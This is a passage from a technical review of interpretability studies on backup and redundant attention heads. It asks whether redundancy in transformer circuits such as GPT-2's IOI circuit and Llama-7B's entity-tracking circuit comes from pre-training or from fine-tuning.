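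| A "base" model that was already instruction-tuned | It follows chat instructions reliably, or its documentation mentions earlier fine-tuning | Repeat the test on the original pre-trained model |

Raw scores are especially misleading when fine-tuning works well. Chhabra and colleagues found that removing groups of heads changed the logit difference much more after fine-tuning, and took this as evidence that the groups had become more capable. But after three passes through the data, the intact model's logit difference had risen from about 3.6 to 11.56. If every component's contribution had grown by the same factor, the effect of removing each group would have more than tripled even though the heads' relative contributions had not changed.

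The choice of format can reverse a result. When Gupta and colleagues tested both models in chat format, fine-tuning seemed to increase caving in four of the six model families. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four. A researcher comparing the effects of lesions in chat format could likewise find no backup in the base model simply because that model wasn't doing the task.

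Using a different prompt for each model can cause a similar problem. *Thinking Sparks!* built each circuit from a normal text and a contrasting one. For the base model, the normal text was an answer in its own style, and the contrasting text was the opening of the reasoning model's reasoning. For the reasoning model, the two were swapped. A head could therefore appear in only one of the circuits because it responds to a style of writing, even if fine-tuning hadn't changed it. Running both texts through both models would show whether the difference comes from the writing style or from fine-tuning.

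The starting model also matters. Some of the same study's experiments began with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A backup present in that model would predate the new training, but it could have come from either pre-training or Meta's fine-tuning. To tell which, a researcher would have to run the lesions on the original Llama-3.2-1B as well.

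## What studies find about pre-training and fine-tuning

Several studies indicate that when a base model can already do a task, fine-tuning mostly strengthens the heads it already uses. There is much less evidence about what happens to backups, because researchers have rarely removed the primary heads and the backups together in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Some published numbers still help narrow down whether pre-training or fine-tuning created a redundant pathway.

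### Why pre-training leaves spare heads

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 small has backup name movers because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But dropout can't explain all compensation, since McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it. Much of that effect came from MLPs suppressing the predicted token less, so it is weaker evidence about backup heads. Training two models that differ only in dropout and comparing how their components interact would test dropout's role directly.

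Rushing and Nanda discuss another possible explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer moves the current prediction part of the way towards the right answer. If an earlier layer contributes less, a later one has more error left to correct, so the model can compensate without dedicated backup components. The compensation should then grow gradually as the earlier layer's contribution shrinks. Gong and colleagues found gradual growth when they weakened the name movers in steps, but a specialised backup could also respond gradually, so this result fits both explanations.

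Heads may also be redundant because they start by learning the same thing. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analysed this mathematically for a single attention layer. The layer receives a sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal, and has to output that one. Each head scores the vectors by comparing them with a direction it has learned, and the layer averages the heads' outputs:

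output = average over heads of Σ (attention weight × vector)

The signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions, in proportions that vary from sequence to sequence. At first, all the heads learn the signal's average direction together, which takes a number of training sequences proportional to D, the length of the vectors. The heads start to differ only after a number proportional to D log D. They then learn the remaining directions one at a time, starting with the one along which the signal varies most. In a simulation with two heads and vectors of length 10,000, the heads began to learn the average direction at about time 1 and began to differ at about time 10, in the paper's units.

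Early in training, then, every head does the same thing, and heads that never separate remain copies of each other. This could explain parallel redundancy, in which several heads contribute all the time, but not a backup that responds to the loss of an earlier head, because no head in a one-layer model receives another head's output.

### When heads take on their roles

Tracking the same heads through pre-training can show when each one starts to matter. *Copying Before Suppression* tracked two fixed sets of heads in models with 160 million parameters. One set copies names, and the other lowers the model's support for the repeated name. The study selected the suppressing heads at a late checkpoint and kept only those that had the same effect on a second set of prompts and when the names were swapped, which left 15 heads in one model and 14 in another. The copying heads were already harming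 the answer during an early phase when the model did worse than chance. The suppressing heads became reliably helpful only later.

A set of heads chosen late in training can miss heads that did the job earlier and then stopped. To find out when a dormant backup formed, a researcher would also have to repeat the joint lesions at every checkpoint. Researchers still don't know when backups arise during pre-training.

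### Fine-tuning strengthens heads that already work

Chhabra and colleagues did the most detailed study of what fine-tuning does to a known circuit with backups. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and searched for the circuit again at seven points. The model's average logit difference rose from about 3.6 to 6.32 after one epoch and to 26.83 after 100. They measured this on the fine-tuning dataset, so some of the later increase could come from the model memorising sentences.

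Existing heads accounted for much of the improvement. Name mover 9.9 attended less to the repeated name and wrote the correct name more strongly. The negative name movers also became stronger, although they lower the correct name's score. When the researchers copied attention patterns from the fine-tuned model into the original one, the circuit's heads performed their functions better, so at least part of the improvement came from changes in where the heads attend.

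They found the same thing on a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. After three epochs of fine-tuning, head 9.1 still picked out the starting year but wrote it more strongly, with the average strength rising from 17.31 to 36.72. An important MLP favoured some later years over earlier ones by up to 40 before fine-tuning and up to 140 after.

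More general training data had a smaller effect on the IOI score. The score was 5.39 in a version of GPT-2 tuned on instructions, 4.50 in one tuned on mathematics papers and 3.46 in one tuned on Wikipedia articles. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the strengthening generalises, but the Wikipedia model shows no strengthening. A fourth model scored 13.51, but its training data included the IOI sentences.

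*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports a similar result for a larger model, Llama-7B, on entity tracking. The prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, and the model completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". The researchers found a circuit of 72 heads in the base model. They ran these heads in three fine-tuned versions, replacing every other head's output with its mean. They also found a circuit in one of the fine-tuned models, Goat-7B, and ran it in all four models. The table gives the accuracies.

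| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | Base model's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices only | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without added matrices | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The 72 heads in the base model's circuit reproduce at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. In Goat, their accuracy is 0.73, higher than that of the entire base model. Random circuits of the same size score about zero. The circuit therefore remained after fine-tuning and became more accurate, and the similar results in Goat and FLoat suggest that this doesn't depend on the fine-tuning method.

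The researchers sorted the heads into groups that read the sentence structure, find the right object's position, pass that position on and fetch the object. Copying the fetching heads' outputs from Goat into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. But those outputs contain the answer, so this result is weak evidence about what Llama's own heads could do. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped a lot, and this is more informative because Llama's own fetching heads still had to use the position to find the object.

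### Whether the added heads are new

Goat's circuit is larger than Llama's, but most of the difference was there before pruning began. For Llama, the researchers started with the 90 highest-ranked heads and pruned 20% of them, leaving 72. For Goat, they started with 200 and pruned 12.5%, leaving 175. They nevertheless take the larger size of Goat's circuit as a sign that fine-tuning added components.

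The last column of the table gives a stronger reason for doubt. When the researchers ran Goat's 175 heads in the base model, with the base model's own weights, accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the base model's own circuit. Many of the heads that fine-tuning seemed to add could therefore already help with the task before fine-tuning. The 175 heads were also more accurate than the full base model, and the researchers suspect this is because the full model contains heads that work against the right answer.

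Chhabra and colleagues also found added heads, which did the same jobs as those in the original circuit. To measure what these heads contribute, they ran the original circuit and the new, larger circuit in the fine-tuned model and took the absolute difference between their scores.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Difference from the original circuit | As a share of the new circuit's score | Circuit's share of the model |
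|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19.3% | 1.92% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19.1% | 1.95% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 9.7% | 1.98% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 0.91 | 5.4% | 2.08% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 1.9% | 2.25% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 0.35 | 1.5% | 2.41% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 1.5% | 2.68% |

Running a circuit alone can hide redundancy, so the new heads may still have mattered by the end, even though these results make them look important only early on. Suppose the new heads contribute 4 to the logit difference while they are active, and the old heads make up 3.6 of that when the new ones are missing. The two circuits would then differ by only 0.4, about the same as if the new heads did almost nothing.

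Redundancy is more plausible because the circuit grew by about 40% between epochs 1 and 100, while the difference the additions made fell by two-thirds. Chhabra and colleagues also report that their circuits did well on minimality, which requires each head to matter once some other heads are removed. Heads that pass this test but add almost nothing to the complete circuit fit what we would expect of backups. Redundancy remains a hypothesis, though, because additions that help the answer and additions that oppose it could also cancel out.

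These results also don't show that the added heads were idle in the original model. About half of the compensation that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small came from heads outside the documented list of backups, which may include some of the heads that Chhabra and colleagues counted as new. Removing the supposedly new heads from the original GPT-2 small, with and without its name movers, would show whether they were already contributing.

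### Tasks the base model does badly

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object to both studies above on the grounds that GPT-2 small gets about 98% of IOI sentences right before any fine-tuning, so there is little need for a new mechanism. They chose five mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning raised accuracy from 16–40% to 79–100%. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to score every connection between components and kept the top 5% as the circuit.

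Connections entered and left the circuit two to three times as often as components did, relative to their initial numbers. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes how components are connected. That would matter for redundancy because a head could become a backup by receiving a new input, even if its function stayed the same.

Some of this change may come from how they measured it. They added up the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so a connection that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice. With a fixed cutoff of 5%, connections near the threshold can also replace one another after tiny changes in score, and interchangeable connections are especially likely to do this. Repeating the search at one checkpoint with fresh examples would show how much of the change is noise.

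A training experiment gives the measurements some support. The researchers fine-tuned the model by adding small trainable matrices, with larger ones in the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random and trained the same number of parameters. So the changed connections help identify layers where training is useful. But the measurements rely on gradients and on running circuits in isolation, not on joint lesions in both models, so they can't show whether any of the new connections lead to a backup.

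The opposite approach is to compare a fine-tuned model with one that had no pre-training. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* tested GPT-2 on a neuroscience task converted into text. The prompt contains figures for the movement and colour of a set of dots and a cue for which of the two to use, and the model has to choose left or right. A GPT-2 trained from scratch needed about ten times as many examples as a fine-tuned one to do equally well.

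Zeroing heads one at a time showed that the fine-tuned model depended most on heads in later layers, such as 8.3, 9.3 and 11.8, while the model trained from scratch depended on heads in its first layer. The same late heads were also important in models fine-tuned with different settings. Their attention patterns didn't look specific to the task, so the study suggests that they developed during pre-training. That seems likely, but the study doesn't report zeroing heads in the base model or zeroing several heads together in either network.

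The paper's other measurements suggest that removing several later heads together might be useful. In the model trained from scratch, a simple classifier could predict the model's choice better from the outputs of later heads than from those of first-layer heads. Yet removing any one later head did little damage. Several later heads may carry the same decision, in which case training on the task alone would have produced redundancy. Or the model may not use the information in those heads.

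### What happens to the backups

When Chhabra and colleagues removed the name mover heads from a fine-tuned GPT-2 small, other heads took over. Wang and colleagues had found the same in the original model, so at least some of the redundancy came from pre-training. How much is unclear, because no one has reported the interaction between the name movers and their backups on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning.

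Backup head 10.10's direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8 in three epochs of fine-tuning, but its share of the whole model's score rose only from 11% to 16%. The evidence for promotion is therefore weaker than the raw increase suggests. The head already behaved much like a name mover in the original model, so fine-tuning may have strengthened it without changing how it worked.

Chhabra and colleagues ablated whole groups of heads before and after fine-tuning, but their results can't show whether the backup heads became more important. They ablated each group with all heads outside the circuit already ablated, so no outside head could compensate. They also reported the changes as absolute values, which don't distinguish a group that supports the answer from one that opposes it.

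Chhabra and colleagues found that self-repair after the removal of name mover 9.9 grew steadily with fine-tuning until an abrupt change. They suggest that dropout and the strengthening of the circuit may have increased the number of backups. But 9.9 also had a larger direct effect after fine-tuning, which could increase self-repair without any added redundancy. If that effect rises from 3 to 9 and the model compensates for 60% of it both times, self-repair rises from 1.8 to 5.4. Dividing self-repair by the direct effect at each checkpoint would distinguish a more redundant model from one that only has a stronger head 9.9.

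The growth could also come from the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) removed the three name movers from the original GPT-2 small and found that weaker suppression by these two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Fine-tuning strengthened the negative name movers, so there was more suppression to lose when head 9.9 was removed.

The entity-tracking study comes closest to comparing joint lesions in a base and a fine-tuned model. The researchers removed each group of heads from the full Llama-7B and Goat-7B, using each model's own circuit to define the groups.

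| Group removed | Heads removed, Llama | Accuracy, Llama | Heads removed, Goat | Accuracy, Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Fetch the object | 40 | 0.19 | 68 | 0.41 |
| Pass on the position | 7 | 0.23 | 28 | 0.13 |
| Find the position | 20 | 0.04 | 40 | 0.06 |
| Read the structure | 5 | 0.58 | 39 | 0.62 |

Without its fetching heads, Llama keeps 29% of its accuracy, while Goat keeps 50% despite losing more heads. This looks like redundancy that fine-tuning created or strengthened, and the researchers suggest that backups may explain why both models still get some answers right.

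The lists of heads suggest a simpler explanation. Only 27 of Llama's 40 fetching heads are also among Goat's 68. Five of the other 13 (14.13, 15.13, 15.18, 18.3 and 18.28) are in Goat's circuit, but in the group that passes on the position, so they were left in place when the researchers removed Goat's fetching heads. If these five still fetch objects in Goat, as they do in Llama, part of the primary group was still working after the removal.

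A second comparison supports this. When the researchers ran each circuit alone and removed its fetching heads, Llama's circuit fell to 0 and Goat's to 0.21. With the same heads removed, the full Llama model scored 0.19 higher than its circuit, and the full Goat model scored 0.20 higher. So heads outside the circuit made about the same difference in both models, and Goat's advantage came from heads inside its circuit. A fair test would remove one combined list of fetching heads from both models.

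### Losing a mechanism and getting it back

Fine-tuning can also disable a circuit even when it has backups. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences that ended in a random name. After three epochs, the model was tested on a sentence about John and Mary. It gave the correct name, "Mary", a logit of 21.70 and gave "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the sentence, 21.40. "Mary" was therefore only about 1.35 times as probable as "Elizabeth".

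The researchers traced the failure to the S-inhibition heads, which had started steering the name movers away from both names instead of only the repeated one. The backups, which probably depend on the same steering signal, also failed.

In a second experiment, the sentences ended in the repeated name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after five epochs, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. Name mover 9.9 now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers now suppressed it. The S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. McDougall and colleagues' results suggest why the negative name movers changed which name they suppressed. In the original model, the name movers control these heads completely on this task, so the heads may have kept suppressing whichever name the name movers promoted, and their own weights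 might not have needed to change.

In a third dataset, a random name replaced the second mention of the subject, so no name appeared twice before the answer. Fine-tuning on this dataset did not significantly change the mechanism.

After the first two kinds of corruption, retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism, made it stronger than before and added some heads. The recovered circuits reproduced 95% and 96% of the full models' scores. Chhabra and colleagues saw the same pattern with the later-year task, where training on impossible date ranges reversed the model's preference and three epochs of correct data restored the original one.

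Quick recovery suggests but doesn't prove that the original mechanism survived in some form, because training on the same correct sentences also strengthens this circuit in an uncorrupted model. A useful control would train a model that never had the circuit and measure how much longer it takes. The experiments also don't test for a loss of redundancy, because the name movers and backups failed together.

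In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) studied whether abilities survive fine-tuning in hidden form, using models whose abilities they knew in advance. Some were transformers with a program written directly into their weights, and others were small models trained on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main task, they took a model that could count one symbol in a string and fine-tuned it to count another.

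In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. A model could then get the right answer by counting the old symbol and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call a small change of this kind, laid over an existing ability, a wrapper. They found three signs that the old ability was still there:

- Removing a few weights or neurons made the model start doing the old task again.
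- A simple linear readout, trained on the model's internal activations, could still recover the old answers.
- A short period of training on the original data revived the ability.

Language models trained on simple children's stories showed similar results. All the fine-tuning in these experiments used learning rates well below those of pre-training, so fine-tuning at higher rates might erase more.

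A backup that stops responding after fine-tuning may therefore be blocked rather than gone. Before classing it as lost, a researcher could reset its weights to the base model's, or briefly retrain the model and repeat the lesions. Jain and colleagues prune several parts of the fine-tuned model at once to see whether an old ability returns, but they don't test whether one group of heads compensates for another.

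### What spreads a job over many heads

Training can also produce more or less overlap between heads depending on how the model computes attention. In Sagitova and colleagues' one-layer model, standard softmax gives each head attention weights that add up to 1. With three signal directions and eight heads, the heads learned different combinations of all three directions, so each direction was spread over every head. The researchers compared this with a rule in which all the heads share one denominator:

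weight = e^score / (average over heads of Σ e^score)

Each head can also add a constant to its scores. Under this alternative to standard softmax, the heads tended to learn one direction each. When the signals were images of handwritten digits, standard softmax heads again mixed several digits, while the alternative produced heads with clearly distinct digits.

The shared denominator also changes what spare heads do. Under standard softmax, a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to something, so it adds noise to the average. With the shared denominator, a head with low scores can contribute almost nothing. When the signal had a limited number of possible forms, the error reached the theoretical minimum once there was a head for each form, and adding more heads had no effect. But Sagitova and colleagues note that in other theoretical models, spare heads do no harm even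 with standard softmax.

The alternative rule would complicate a search for backups. If someone removed a head from both the output and the shared denominator, the remaining weights would automatically rise to keep the same total. Other heads would then contribute more without having learned to act as backups, much as they do when LayerNorm rescales the residual stream after a lesion.

Limiting which heads can learn a job can also concentrate it in fewer heads. Singh and colleagues did this by training small networks with only one active head in the second layer. Fine-tuning one group of models with many trainable heads and another with only a few would show whether a fine-tuned behaviour becomes redundant because more heads are free to learn it.
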